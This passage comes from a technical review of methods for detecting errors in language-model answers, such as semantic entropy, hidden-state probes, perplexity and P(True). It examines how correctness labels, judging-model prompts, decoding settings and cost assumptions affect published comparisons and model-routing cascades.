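The paper's headline figure, a performance drop of "up to 45.9%", overstates the decline. It refers to perplexity, whose AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.584. That is a drop of 31% from the original value, but the paper's calculation divides the difference by the lower value.

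The link between length and error is only partly a labeling artifact. Answers that the judging model marked wrong also tended to be longer, and length alone still had an AUROC of about 0.64. With worked examples in the prompt, the mean length of Mistral's sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.713, close to semantic entropy's 0.732. Santilli and colleagues may have found length less useful because they asked for one-sentence answers, which limits how much length can vary. Janiak and colleagues also repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers without changing any facts. After four repetitions, the AUROC under ROUGE on the Google queries rose from 0.852 to 0.964.

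### Choosing labels that suit a method

If rankings depend on the correctness function, researchers can make a method look better by choosing the function after seeing the results. Ielanskyi and colleagues measured how much this could help. They ranked 14 estimators on question-answering tasks and counted how often each came in the top three. They compared each estimator's count in a reference ranking, which averaged the results from several judging models, with its count under whichever correctness function suited it best.

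| Estimator | Share of cases in top three, reference | Share in top three, most favorable function |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | 0.312 | 0.562 |
| Least likely token | 0.125 | 0.500 |
| Perplexity | 0.125 | 0.444 |
| Log-probability of the greedy answer | 0.375 | 0.688 |
| P(True) | 0.250 | 0.375 |
| Semantic entropy, not length-normalized | 0.125 | 0.333 |
| Semantic entropy, length-normalized | 0.562 | 0.667 |

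Length-normalized semantic entropy did best in the reference ranking, and a favorable choice could improve its result less. This seems inconsistent with the paper's conclusion that length normalization was harmful in nearly every setting.

Some of the disagreement between correctness functions comes from a software problem. ROUGE-2 counts matching pairs of words, and BLEU counts matches of up to four words. The standard programs return zero if either text has fewer than two words for ROUGE-2, or fewer than four for BLEU. Most reference answers in these datasets have only one or two words, so an answer identical to its reference can score zero.

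Ielanskyi and colleagues propose several remedies. The simplest is to label the answers with several judging models and prompts, compute an AUROC from each set of labels and average the results. With a single judging model, the standard deviation of the AUROC could reach 0.04, as large as many differences between methods. Four judgments roughly halved it, and using more than ten reduced it little further. All the judging for their experiments cost about $40. Averaging can't remove an error that all the judging models share, such as one caused by a faulty reference.

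Another remedy is to use tasks that a program can check exactly, such as code with unit tests or text that must satisfy stated constraints. This removes the need for a judging model, but a method that works on code may not work on factual questions. A further suggestion is to test whether uncertainty rises when a question has no answer or when the words of the source passage are shuffled. These tests need no correctness labels, but they don't measure error detection directly.

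They combine all these results using Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. Each pairing of model and dataset counts as a game between two estimators, and the one with the higher AUROC wins. A 400-point lead means odds of about ten to one of winning the next game. The rating doesn't depend on the size of each win, so an estimator that always wins by 0.001 gets the same rating as one that always wins by 0.1. In their experiments, no estimator was best at everything, and simple methods were often competitive, especially outside question answering.

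### When the judging model's prompt changes

Judging models are also sensitive to wording. Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, gave five judging models an original prompt and four paraphrases for each of various grading tasks. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Running an identical prompt five times gave a kappa of 0.89. When the prompts differed, kappa averaged 0.47 for grading answer correctness, ranging from 0.20 for Qwen3-VL to 0.85 for GPT-oss-120B. People who graded answers under the same reworded instructions reached 0.80.

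The rewording also changed which model ranked first. When one judging model graded four others on SQuAD questions, their ranks changed in 43.3% of comparisons between prompts. GPT-4o ranked from first to third, depending on the prompt.

These figures probably overstate the problem for right-or-wrong labels. The correctness task used a scale from 1 to 5, and this kind of kappa treats a change from 4 to 5 as a full disagreement, although both grades might mean "right". On yes-or-no tasks, the original prompt matched the majority verdict in 94.7% of cases, but this is not conclusive either, because those tasks asked about conversation quality, not factual correctness. Their kappa was also low, since two prompts that nearly always produce "yes" will often agree by chance, and kappa corrects for that.

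If rewording the grading prompt flipped 5% of labels at random, a true AUROC of 0.80 would fall to 0.77 with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. But rewording may also make the grading stricter or more lenient, which changes the labels of particular kinds of answers. For example, if the reference is "1 October 1998" and the model answers "1998", one prompt may lead to the label "right" and another to "wrong", and the labels of all similar answers will change too.

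Subasic and colleagues found that combining verdicts from several prompts brought the verdicts closer to human ratings. The best rule kept only cases where more than half of the prompts gave the same grade. Part of its advantage may come from dropping hard cases, and the study did not compare it with running the same prompt several times. Sensible precautions for correctness labels are to publish the exact prompt, repeat the analysis with a few paraphrases and check a sample by hand.

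If the same judging model labels both the training and test answers, an estimator trained on those labels, such as a hidden-state probe, can learn that model's mistakes and get credit for them. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) avoids this by using Qwen2.5-32B for the training labels and Llama-3.1-70B for the test labels. Both models check each answer against the reference instead of judging its truth on their own.

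### Who gains and who loses

ROUGE's length bias usually puts semantic entropy at a disadvantage in comparisons, even when it raises semantic entropy's AUROC. With Mistral, ROUGE labels raised the AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.712 to 0.782, but raised those of answer length and EigenScore much more. EigenScore also uses sampled answers, so the bias doesn't put all sampling methods at a disadvantage. Kuhn and colleagues used ROUGE labels in 2023, which makes their exact AUROCs less reliable. The *Nature* experiment used GPT-4 to label its sentence-length answers, so this bias cannot explain semantic entropy's lead there. Random errors in those labels would have made the lead look smaller than it was.

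Ilia and Aziz compared automated correctness functions with human labels for scoring seven estimators. They used answers from four Llama and Qwen models to 100 TriviaQA questions and 200 AmbigQA questions, half of the latter ambiguous. Poor correctness functions often did the most harm to the estimator that ranked best under human labels. For Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, that estimator was the share of sampled answers that did not contradict the main answer. Its average rank was 1.5 under correctness functions that matched human labels well, but 6.3 under poor ones. Entropy over exact strings ranked last under human labels, but its average rank was 1.3 under the poor functions. Both estimators rely on repeated sampling, so bad labels can favor one sampling method over another.

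When estimators were scored against human labels, semantic entropy was neither best nor worst in any of the 12 combinations of model and question set. These rankings are also uncertain, because each combination had only 100 questions, which gives an AUROC a standard error of about 0.05 if half of the answers are wrong.

Low scores that seem to come from faulty labels may have other causes. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (Mittal and Mittal, 2026) tested four detectors on two 3-billion-parameter models. On TruthfulQA, with labels from word overlap, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.51 for both models, and the other detectors scored between 0.46 and 0.59. The same detectors scored between 0.69 and 0.89 on TriviaQA. Mittal and Mittal would expect less than 30% of the TruthfulQA answers to be right, but the labels marked about 60% right, so they blame the labels. That is plausible, but semantic entropy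 would do badly on TruthfulQA's common misconceptions even with perfect labels if the models repeated them in every sample.

Their TriviaQA labels are doubtful as well. Exact matching, with word overlap as a fallback, marked only 12 answers (6.0%) and 5 answers (2.5%) as right, too few to rank the detectors. In the experiments of Ielanskyi and colleagues, judging models marked 58% of the TriviaQA answers from Phi-3.5, another small model, as right, so the matching rule may have missed correct answers.

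It is still unclear whether judging models favor semantic entropy. Labeling answers requires much the same decision as clustering them. Suppose a strict entailment judge separates "1998" from "1 October 1998", which raises the entropy. The high entropy counts as a successful detection if the judging model is equally strict and marks "1998" wrong, but as a false alarm if the judging model is lenient. Santilli and colleagues warn against using one model in both roles, and the *Nature* experiment used two related ones, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Santilli and colleagues also suspect that judging models and stated confidence may respond to the same features of writing style. Measuring either effect would require many more human-labeled answers than these audits collected.

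## Head-to-head comparisons with other estimators

Published rankings of uncertainty estimators conflict. Hidden-state probes beat every sampling method in one study and lose to the plain probability of the answer in another. Semantic entropy led the *Nature* comparison in 2024 but came near the bottom of a large benchmark in 2026. Much of this disagreement probably comes from differences in how the studies set up their tests.

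### What a comparison must hold fixed

A fair comparison keeps these conditions the same for every estimator:

- the answers being judged, because greedy answers and random samples contain different errors
- the prompt, including its instructions and worked examples
- the decoding settings, which affect both the answers and their probabilities
- the number of generations, because extra samples improve most sampling methods
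- access to the model's weights and to labeled training questions

The number of sampled answers matters even when two methods use the same formula. With five answers, discrete semantic entropy can take only seven values, so many questions get the same score. Ten answers allow about 40 values.

Access to information is the hardest condition to equalize. A probe trained on thousands of labeled questions from the test dataset uses information that semantic entropy does not. A study can reduce this advantage by testing the probe on a dataset it was not trained on. It can also use labels for both methods, as Liang and colleagues did when they trained classifiers on features of sampled answers.

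Comparisons should also use the same correctness labels for all estimators, since label errors can change how the estimators rank. Studies that use scores to route questions between models should check whether a score adds information beyond the question's apparent difficulty.

### Scoring an answer or scoring a question

Researchers who try to meet all these conditions still have to decide what the estimators are scoring. A probe that reads the end of an answer scores that answer, while semantic entropy scores the question and has the same value whichever answer the user sees. In the sotorasib example, where ten samples split six, three and one, the entropy is 0.90 nats whether the system returns the correct G12C or the incorrect G12D.

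Suppose a test supplies one right and one wrong answer to each question. A question-level score $u(q)$ is the same for both, so the right answers and the wrong answers have identical sets of scores. If $q$ and $q'$ are two questions drawn at random, then

$$\text{AUROC} = P\bigl(u(q) > u(q')\bigr) + \tfrac{1}{2}P\bigl(u(q) = u(q')\bigr) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

by symmetry. This result holds for every question-level estimator, however well it predicts the model's own mistakes.

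Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, ran a test of this kind on three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, quantized to four bits per weight. The test used up to 400 items from each of four datasets, which supplied the answers, half of them right and half wrong. The probes read the model's hidden state at the end of each supplied answer, while the sampling methods drew new answers from the prompt alone and measured how much those answers varied.

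| Estimator | Extra answers | AUROC, 12 combinations of model and dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0 | 0.904–1.000 |
| EigenScore | 10 | 0.433–0.529 |
| Agreement, exact match | 5 | 0.467–0.505 |
| Agreement, embedding similarity | 5 | 0.425–0.541 |

With 200 right and 200 wrong answers, the AUROC of an uninformative score has a standard error of about 0.03, so the sampling results are roughly what such a score would produce, as expected from the symmetry argument. Aiersilan acknowledges that probes have a "structural advantage" here and expects sampling to do better on answers that the model writes itself. He still concludes that probing is more effective than sampling in this setting and takes less compute, but the design can't establish this.

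The experiment did not include semantic entropy. The paper suggests that clustering by meaning or drawing more samples might help, but neither can make a question-level score distinguish between two answers to the same prompt. A score for each answer could work, such as the share of samples that disagree with the supplied answer. In the sotorasib example, that share is 0.4 for G12C and 0.7 for G12D. SelfCheckGPT makes a similar comparison.

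The probe results also call for some caution. The synthetic dataset has 400 statements built from only 78 facts, such as capitals and chemical symbols, so the same facts almost certainly appear in both the training and test sets, and the AUROC of 1.000 may partly reflect memorization. On HaluEval, whose wrong answers are machine-written, the spread of attention in the model's first layer alone gave an AUROC of 0.866 to 0.941. Aiersilan attributes this to attention concentrating on the supporting passage, but a signal this early in the network could also reflect something superficial, such as answer length. Each probe score comes from the best layer for that model and dataset, although Aiersilan estimates that fixing one layer in advance would lower the AUROC by at most 0.02.

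Both kinds of estimator can be tested on the model's own answers, but the probe still has an advantage because it has access to the answer being judged. If a model answers a question correctly 60% of the time and the test judges one random sample, no question-level score can distinguish correct samples from incorrect ones. Judging a low-temperature answer, as the *Nature* experiment did, reduces this problem because that answer varies less.

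### Probes against cheaper scores

Mahaut and colleagues (2024), whose paraphrase test appears above, evaluated the two tasks separately. The first was to judge whether a given statement is true. They took about 34,000 facts from Wikipedia and made a false version of each by swapping in another object of the same type, such as "Victor Hugo was born in China". The probes were trained on 54,000 of these statements, and their AUPRC was on average 0.3 higher than that of sequence probability. Only the stated confidence of one Mistral model came close to the probes. The sampling method could not be used on this task because the statements were already written, so there were no answers to sample.

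In the second task, the estimators had to predict whether the model would answer a question correctly, and they saw only the question. The probes, trained on 11,000 labeled questions, again performed best, though their highest AUPRC was about 0.1 lower than on statements. Most other methods were close to chance. This design puts methods that score answers at a disadvantage. With no answer to score, "sequence probability" became the average log-probability of the words in the question, a much weaker signal than the probability of the model's answer.

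Mahaut and colleagues acknowledge that training gives probes an advantage. When they tested the statement probes on facts from another dataset, AUPRC fell by between 0.15 and 0.31, leaving scores of 0.59 to 0.81. Chance was 0.5 because half of those statements were true. The probes had learned something general, but their lead on familiar data overstates how well they would work on new topics.

Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) found the opposite ranking in *Detection Without Correction*. They compared linear probes with length-normalized answer probability, using seven models' own greedy answers to 500 TriviaQA questions. The models ranged from 117 million to 7 billion parameters. Answer probability had the higher AUROC for the five largest, including Qwen2.5-7B (0.752 against 0.671 for the probe), even though the probe's score came from the best layer and token position. The probe had the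 higher AUROC for the two smallest.

Cross-validation left only about 400 questions for training, which probably weakened these probes. They also read only the states just before the answer and at its first few tokens, whereas Aiersilan's probes read the state at the end. Roy and colleagues point out that reading the state before the answer lets a system decline a question without writing anything. For Qwen2.5-7B, the AUROC at that point was 0.630.

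### A benchmark with shared samples

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets and controlled more of the conditions. For each question, the program stored one main answer, five further samples drawn at temperature 1, the token probabilities and the hidden states. Every detector scored the same main answer, and the sampling methods all used the same five samples if they could use them. GPT-4o-mini supplied the correctness labels. Trained detectors learned from 60% of each dataset, with 20% set aside for testing.

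The table gives the AUROC averaged over the question-answering datasets. SAPLMA is a probe trained on correctness labels, and self-evaluation is the basic version of P(True).

| Estimator | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | 0.810 | 0.760 | 0.809 | 0.740 |
| Semantic entropy probe | 0.810 | 0.658 | 0.648 | 0.729 |
| Perplexity | 0.760 | 0.712 | 0.666 | 0.672 |
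| Self-evaluation | 0.716 | 0.685 | 0.769 | 0.739 |
| SelfCheckGPT, entailment version | 0.737 | 0.698 | 0.626 | 0.629 |
| Word overlap between samples | 0.657 | 0.710 | 0.595 | 0.609 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.625 | 0.660 | 0.590 | 0.587 |

Semantic entropy did worse on all four models than perplexity, which needs no extra answers. This is strong evidence that a single-pass score can be competitive, and that a probe can beat both when labeled questions from the same dataset are available. OpenHalDet does not show how the probe would do without such questions, and Kossen and colleagues found that probes of this kind transferred less well to new datasets than entropy probes did.

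Semantic entropy's score is low enough to raise doubts about how the benchmark computed it. On Llama-3.1-8B, semantic entropy scored 0.625, while the probe trained to imitate it scored 0.810. Entropy computed from five answers is noisy, and a probe can beat it because training on many questions averages out some of the noise, but a gap of 0.185 seems too large for noise alone. Kossen and colleagues found that semantic entropy scored higher than the probe on new datasets, as did Shi and colleagues in their tests with agents.

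Clustering may explain semantic entropy's lower scores, because word overlap used the same five samples and beat it on all four models. The gap was much larger on mathematics problems, where word overlap scored 0.747 on Llama-3.1-8B and semantic entropy scored 0.509. Those answers include a chain of reasoning, so the entailment judge may put each one in its own cluster even when the final numbers agree. Two of the eight question-answering datasets are multiple choice, and the judge may have little to compare if the answers are just option letters.

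No method performed best in every test. On code generation with Llama-3.1-8B, EigenScore had the highest AUROC, 0.721, although it was among the weakest on question answering. On a tool-use dataset, SAPLMA scored 0.932, perplexity 0.832 and semantic entropy 0.602. Li and colleagues also conclude that access to a model's internals doesn't guarantee better detection, because the average scores of the three access groups are close. On Llama-3.2-3B, they were 0.661 for text-only methods, 0.665 for methods that use probabilities and 0.659 for methods that use internals. But a user would choose the best available method, and the last group's average depends heavily on which weak methods the benchmark includes, since its scores range from 0.567 to 0.755.

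The benchmark also measured how long it took to score 100 answers with Llama-3.2-3B, including generating the samples. Methods that sample repeatedly were consistently slower than those that reuse the main answer. The extra time brought little benefit on question answering, but sampling was more competitive on reasoning and code.

### Ranking well and being well calibrated

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Some users also need a score to work as a probability, so that about 70% of the answers with a confidence of 0.7 are right. Expected calibration error measures how far the scores are from this. It sorts answers by confidence into bins, usually ten, and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighted by the number of answers in each.

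An estimator can do well on calibration error and badly on AUROC, or the reverse. If a model answers 30% of questions correctly, giving every answer a confidence of 0.3 produces a calibration error of 0 but an AUROC of 0.5. In experiments for their review, *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models*, Abbasli, Toyoda and colleagues (2025) found that rescaling Qwen2.5-7B's confidence on Natural Questions cut the calibration error from 0.539 to 0.016 but left the AUROC at 0.617.

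Semantic entropy had the lowest calibration error in the review on Natural Questions, at about 0.02 to 0.03 for both Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The best of the other methods had an error of 0.186 for Llama and 0.097 for Mistral. Entropy isn't a probability, though, so its calibration error depends partly on how it is converted into a confidence. On TriviaQA, semantic entropy did not consistently beat single-pass methods on AUROC. Abbasli and colleagues treat this as a trade-off between quality and computation.

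The review also covers newer commercial models, which often allow fewer kinds of estimator. For GPT-5.2, it reports that verbalized confidence had an AUROC of 0.595 on TriviaQA and 0.648 on Natural Questions. These results are limited by their labels, which counted an answer as right if its BLEU score reached 0.3, because BLEU is unreliable for short reference answers. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, the average BLEU of GPT-4's TriviaQA answers fell from 0.721 to 0.051, probably more because of the longer format than a loss of knowledge.

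### Whether rankings carry over to small models

Mittal and Mittal tested whether a ranking of estimators from one model holds for another. They used two small models quantized to four bits, which is typical for phones and laptops. Each model answered 200 TriviaQA questions. Three of the four estimators used five samples per question, and the fourth used the token probabilities of the main answer.

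| Estimator | Llama-3.2-3B, AUROC (95% interval) | Qwen2.5-3B, AUROC (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap with samples | 0.836 (0.746–0.908) | 0.873 (0.767–0.965) |
| SelfCheckGPT, entailment version | 0.723 (0.543–0.883) | 0.856 (0.720–0.960) |
| Token probability | 0.718 (0.573–0.838) | 0.887 (0.815–0.946) |
| Semantic entropy | 0.691 (0.499–0.859) | 0.892 (0.798–0.964) |

Semantic entropy came last on one model and first on the other. The rank correlation between the two models' orderings is −0.80, and Mittal and Mittal conclude that the ranking "actively inverts". The data are too limited to support that conclusion. With only four methods, two random orderings have a correlation of −0.80 or lower one time in six. There were also few right answers, with only five from Qwen, so each of those determines a fifth of Qwen's AUROC. The best and worst methods on Qwen differed by only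 0.036. The paper describes the result as a single counterexample rather than a general finding.

Word overlap requires sampling, although the audit also presents it as a low-compute baseline that does not. By the paper's own description, it compares the main answer with the five sampled answers. It does not need the entailment judge, but the judge usually accounts for little of the computing time, and the model must still generate all the extra text. Token probability is the only one of the four methods that avoids sampling. Its interval overlaps those of the sampling methods on both models, but intervals this wide could hide a large difference.

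### How decoding settings change the scores

A decoding rule can affect an estimator's performance by changing the answers, and therefore the mistakes, and by changing the probabilities from which the estimator computes its score. In *Decoding Uncertainty*, Hashimoto, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2025) measured the combined effect for deterministic rules. They used the prediction–rejection ratio to evaluate each answer's probability as an uncertainty score. A ratio of 100 means that rejecting the most uncertain answers first works as well as rejecting the worst ones first. A negative ratio means that good answers tended to receive higher uncertainty than bad ones.

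| Decoding rule | Llama 2 7B, trivia | Llama 2 7B, translation | Llama 3 8B, translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 63.0 | 46.5 | 82.3 |
| Beam search (keeps several partial answers) | 63.6 | 52.9 | 48.1 |
| Contrastive search (discourages repetition) | 63.7 | 42.0 | 84.9 |
| Contrastive decoding (favors tokens that a smaller model rates lower) | 16.0 | 54.2 | −57.1 |
| SLED (adjusts token scores using the model's earlier layers) | −12.7 | −61.4 | Not reported |

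Contrastive decoding hurt the score badly on trivia and helped on translation with Llama 2, but hurt it badly on translation with Llama 3. A ranking obtained with one decoding rule may therefore not hold for another rule, or even for the same rule with a different model. Contrastive search had the best average score for two of the three models, but it beat greedy decoding by only about half a point on one and one point on the other.

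Part of this instability comes from how the experiment calculated the scores. With SLED, the average negative log-probability of a trivia answer was about −1,721. A probability can't be greater than one, so its negative log can't be below zero. The program must therefore have used adjusted numbers that were no longer probabilities. Rescoring each finished answer with the unmodified model would avoid this and show how much of the instability comes from the answers themselves.

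Hashimoto and colleagues did not systematically test semantic entropy. Foodeei, Fan and Jaggi (2025) measured it in *Semantic uncertainty in advanced decoding methods for LLM generation*, using ten generations per question from Llama 3.1 8B. On 500 SQuAD questions, ordinary sampling at temperature 0.4 gave averages of 0.41 nats of semantic entropy and 1.86 meaning clusters. Chain-of-thought decoding, which starts the ten answers with different first tokens and continues each from there without asking the model to reason, gave 1.53 nats and 5.07 clusters.

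Exact-match accuracy fell only from 27.6% to 24.3%, so the model had not become nearly four times as uncertain about the facts. The method forces the model to begin some answers with unlikely tokens, then counts those answers as ordinary samples. A system with a threshold of 1 nat would flag far more questions after this change in decoding. Sun and colleagues avoided the distortion by giving less weight to answers with unlikely replacement tokens.

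Speculative sampling had a much smaller effect. It speeds up generation by letting a small model propose tokens that the large model accepts or rejects, and in theory it leaves the large model's distribution unchanged. When the model summarized 500 news articles, average semantic entropy was 1.01 nats with ordinary sampling and 1.10 with speculative sampling. Entropy varied so much between articles that this difference could easily be due to chance.

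These results do not necessarily contradict the report in *Nature* by Farquhar and colleagues that semantic entropy is not particularly sensitive to sampling settings. Foodeei and colleagues measured the size of the score, not how well it detects errors, and a similar rise on every question would barely change the AUROC. The *Nature* finding also concerns ordinary random sampling, so we cannot infer the same stability when a decoder forces answers to differ, or at temperatures so low that the answers hardly vary. In the experiments by Song and colleagues, semantic entropy was weak at a temperature of 0.3.

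### Spending ten answers in three ways

Suppose a system's compute budget allows ten sampled answers per question. It can use them to calculate semantic entropy, to help the model grade its answer with P(True), or to take a majority vote. The first two methods estimate whether the answer is wrong without changing it, while the vote can replace it.

Suppose the system's low-temperature answer to the sotorasib question is G12D, which is incorrect. Semantic entropy is 0.90 nats, which may or may not exceed the threshold. P(True) has the model judge whether G12D is correct with the ten samples in its prompt, so the judgment can reflect that only three of them support it. The vote returns the correct answer, G12C, and its 0.6 share of the samples can serve as a confidence score. A vote is most likely to differ from the low-temperature answer when the best-supported meaning is spread over many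 wordings, each with a low probability.

The three methods need similar but not equal amounts of compute. The vote needs no separate low-temperature answer, so it generates one answer fewer than semantic entropy or P(True). Semantic entropy and a vote on free-text answers both need clustering, while P(True) uses one grading pass instead. For 20-token answers, the model reads about 200 tokens of samples in that pass and produces a single token. If the grading prompt also includes 20 solved examples that each list ten answers, they add roughly 5,000 input tokens, but they are the same for every question, so the system can cache them.

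AUROC can't compare all three uses, because the vote changes which answers are right. In the invented results below, which illustrate this, each system answers 100 questions but withholds the 20 answers with the lowest confidence.

| | Semantic entropy | P(True) | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers before withholding any | 70 | 70 | 74 |
| Wrong answers among the 20 withheld | 14 | 12 | 12 |
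| Right answers among the 80 given | 64 | 62 | 66 |
| AUROC of the decision to withhold | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |

Semantic entropy has the highest AUROC, but the vote gives users more right answers, so comparing only AUROCs would lead to choosing the worse system. The vote has already corrected some of the errors that disagreement makes easy to detect, and the remaining ones are harder to find.

Rejection accuracy, which Farquhar and colleagues report alongside AUROC, is a better measure for this purpose. It is the accuracy of the answers that remain after a system withholds the most uncertain ones, and the area under its curve summarizes accuracy across all thresholds. It rises both when a method improves answers and when it withholds bad ones. The threshold still matters, because on the 150 biography claims, discrete semantic entropy had better rejection accuracy than the alternatives until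 the system had rejected about 20% of the claims.

The *Nature* experiment comes closest to comparing the first two uses with equal compute. Both methods used ten samples and judged the same low-temperature answer. P(True) also received solved examples, so its lower score did not come from having less information. But the models date from 2023 or earlier, so semantic entropy's lead may not hold for current ones.

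In OpenHalDet, the sampling methods all use the same five samples, but the self-evaluation method judges the answer without using them. Self-evaluation therefore needs much less compute, and it still beat semantic entropy on question answering with all four models. The audit by Mittal and Mittal also shares samples between methods but leaves out P(True). Lamb and colleagues come closest to the third use, since they pick the final answer from the clusters instead of generating it separately.

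None of these experiments compares semantic entropy, P(True) and a majority vote on the same ten samples. Such a test would need little extra generation, because all three methods can reuse one stored set of answers. Researchers would have to label the voted answers separately and report rejection accuracy for each method. They could also test a combination that shows the voted answer only when semantic entropy is low enough.

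## Tests in deciding when to call a larger model

In a cascade, a small model answers every question first. If its uncertainty score is above a threshold, the system escalates the question, meaning it calls a larger, more capable model and returns that model's answer instead. The aim is to get most of the larger model's accuracy without paying to call it on every question. This is a demanding test for semantic entropy, because the money spent on extra samples from the small model could buy an answer from the larger one.

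### The break-even rule

*Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, a study by a team at Cisco, gives a rule for when the samples are worth their cost. Let one small-model answer cost 1 unit and one large-model answer cost $g$ units. The system draws $k$ small-model answers to every question and escalates a share $r$ of the questions, so it spends $k + rg$ per question on average. Always calling the large model costs $g$. The cascade is cheaper only if $k + rg < g$, or

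$$g > \frac{k}{1-r}$$

With ten samples per question and 30% of questions escalated, this approach costs less than always calling the large model only if a large-model answer costs more than 14.3 times as much as a small-model one. A single-pass score needs only one small-model answer per question, which lowers the break-even ratio to 1.43 at the same escalation rate. These figures exclude the entailment judge, which accounts for a larger share of the cost when the answering model is small.

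The ratio $g$ compares prices per answer, not per token. If the large model charges 12 times as much per token but the small one writes a chain of reasoning ten times as long as the large model's output, $g$ is only 1.2.

Few pairs of models differ enough in cost to justify drawing ten samples from the smaller one. Kotte (2026), in *UCCI*, timed models with 4 and 12 billion parameters on the same type of GPU and found that the larger took 3.02 times as long, so four samples from the smaller would cost more than one call to the larger. Partly for this reason, Kotte rejected semantic entropy and used the gap between the two most likely tokens in a single answer. The cascade, which extracted camera settings from search queries, reportedly cost 31% less than always using the larger model. However, this figure omits the cost of running the small model on escalated queries, which it must answer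 first to produce the score. The reported costs imply that about 53% of queries were escalated, and including the small model's work on them reduces the saving to about 13%.

Samples can run in parallel, so waiting time need not grow in proportion to their number. *Agreement-Based Cascading for Efficient Inference* (Kolawole, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) models the waiting time for $k$ equally large models as $k^{1-\rho}$ times that for one, where $\rho$ is 0 if they run in sequence and 1 if they run fully in parallel. Applying this formula to ten samples with $\rho = 0.5$ lowers the break-even ratio from 14.3 to 4.5.

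### Results on grade-school mathematics

The Cisco team tested semantic entropy on 250 GSM8K problems, with Gemma 3 1B as the small model and Gemma 3 12B as the large one. They used a variant of the *Nature* method that took less computation. A program extracted the final number from each sampled solution, and they computed discrete semantic entropy on those numbers alone. Clustering full answers had failed in an earlier trial, where samples that all named Canberra as Australia's capital got the maximum entropy because they added different invented details. The results therefore describe agreement between final answers more than between free texts.

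With ten samples, entropy predicted the small model's errors with an AUROC of 0.871, compared with 0.647 for average token log-probability. On a separate set of 150 problems, the AUROC for entropy was 0.863. Escalating the 56% of problems with the highest entropy to the larger model produced 52.8% correct answers, compared with 43.5% when escalating the same share at random. This gain of 9.3 percentage points was the largest at any escalation rate.

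The study describes the comparison as being at matched cost, but it matches only the share of problems escalated, and random routing needs no samples. The study takes $g$ as 12 from the parameter counts and puts entropy routing at 16.7 units per problem, random routing at 6.7 and always using the large model at 12. By these figures, entropy routing uses more compute than calling the large model on every problem.

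Fewer samples changed this result. The table shows a new run on the same problems, in which some scores combined entropy with token log-probability.

| Samples and score | AUROC, small model's errors | Share escalated | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, combined | 0.804 | 70% | 50.0% | 11.4 |
| 5, entropy | 0.865 | 55% | 52.0% | 11.6 |
| 5, combined | 0.852 | 40% | 50.8% | 9.8 |
| 10, entropy | 0.862 | 55% | 51.2% | 16.6 |
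| Large model only | – | – | 48.4% | 12.0 |

Five samples detected errors as well as ten and made routing use slightly less compute than always using the large model. The evidence for higher accuracy is weaker, because the lead of 52.0% over 48.4% is nine problems and the team chose the escalation rates from results on the same problem set. The compute ratio is also estimated from model size rather than measured.

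The large model's 48.4% accuracy is also a concern because it is low for a 12-billion-parameter model on grade-school problems. The experiment limited answers to 256 tokens, which may have cut off some solutions. Extracting the last number from an unfinished solution could give a different wrong answer in each sample, making those errors unusually easy to detect with entropy.

*Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Mudgal, 2026) tested routing with five samples on seven pairs of small models. Accuracy rose by up to 50 points over the small model alone, but each test had only 20 to 50 questions, and the paper does not report results for the larger model on its own. In one test, the system escalated 80% of questions from a 360-million-parameter model to one 10.6 times as large. At that escalation rate, drawing five samples first saves money only if the larger model is more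 than 25 times as large, so always using the larger model would probably have been cheaper.

Entropy detected Gemma 3 1B's errors well on GSM8K. In Mudgal's tests, however, the model had almost no entropy because it kept repeating the same wrong answers, and routing gave no gain. Those tests were mostly multiple choice with very short answers, while GSM8K solutions contain several steps where samples can diverge.

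### Controlling for question difficulty

An entropy score can predict errors just because hard questions produce both mistakes and disagreement among sampled answers. If a system can judge difficulty from the question's wording, it can decide when to call the larger model without sampling. The Cisco team therefore evaluated a difficulty measure alongside entropy.

On 96 synthetic arithmetic problems, semantic entropy was compared with a difficulty rule, the number of digits multiplied by the number of operations, which a simple program can compute from the question. Across two runs, semantic entropy had AUROCs of 0.830 and 0.867 for detecting the small model's errors, and the difficulty rule had 0.839 and 0.830, so sampling had no clear benefit over the rule. The two runs used the same problems and models, so the difference of 0.037 between the entropy scores shows how much resampling alone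 can change an AUROC.

On GSM8K, the team measured difficulty by the number of calculation lines in the reference solution, which a real router wouldn't have. Even with this information, the difficulty control reached an AUROC of only 0.649, compared with 0.871 for entropy. A second version of the control, which used the error rate on other problems of similar difficulty, reached 0.558. This version can capture an outcome that is most common at medium difficulty, but its estimates are noisy, so the team recommends comparing a score with whichever version does better.

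Counting solution steps may still miss clues in the question. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) tested a classifier trained on question embeddings from a text encoder with 22.7 million parameters. The classifier predicted Llama 3 8B's errors on six datasets with AUROCs of 0.67 to 0.83, without any information from Llama. Topic and question format explain part of this; yes-or-no questions, for example, are easy to guess. On the dataset with the highest score, the AUROC fell from 0.83 to 0.58 when the test topics were absent from training.

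The Cisco team ran something close to this stronger control on GSM8K. Their system embedded each question and looked up the outcomes of similar ones in a store of 150 problems. The lookup predicted the small model's errors with an AUROC of 0.607, compared with 0.872 for entropy on the same test. This makes it more likely that entropy carried information about the particular problem. A larger store or a trained classifier might narrow the gap, and a lookup takes far less compute than ten samples.

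### Errors that escalation can fix

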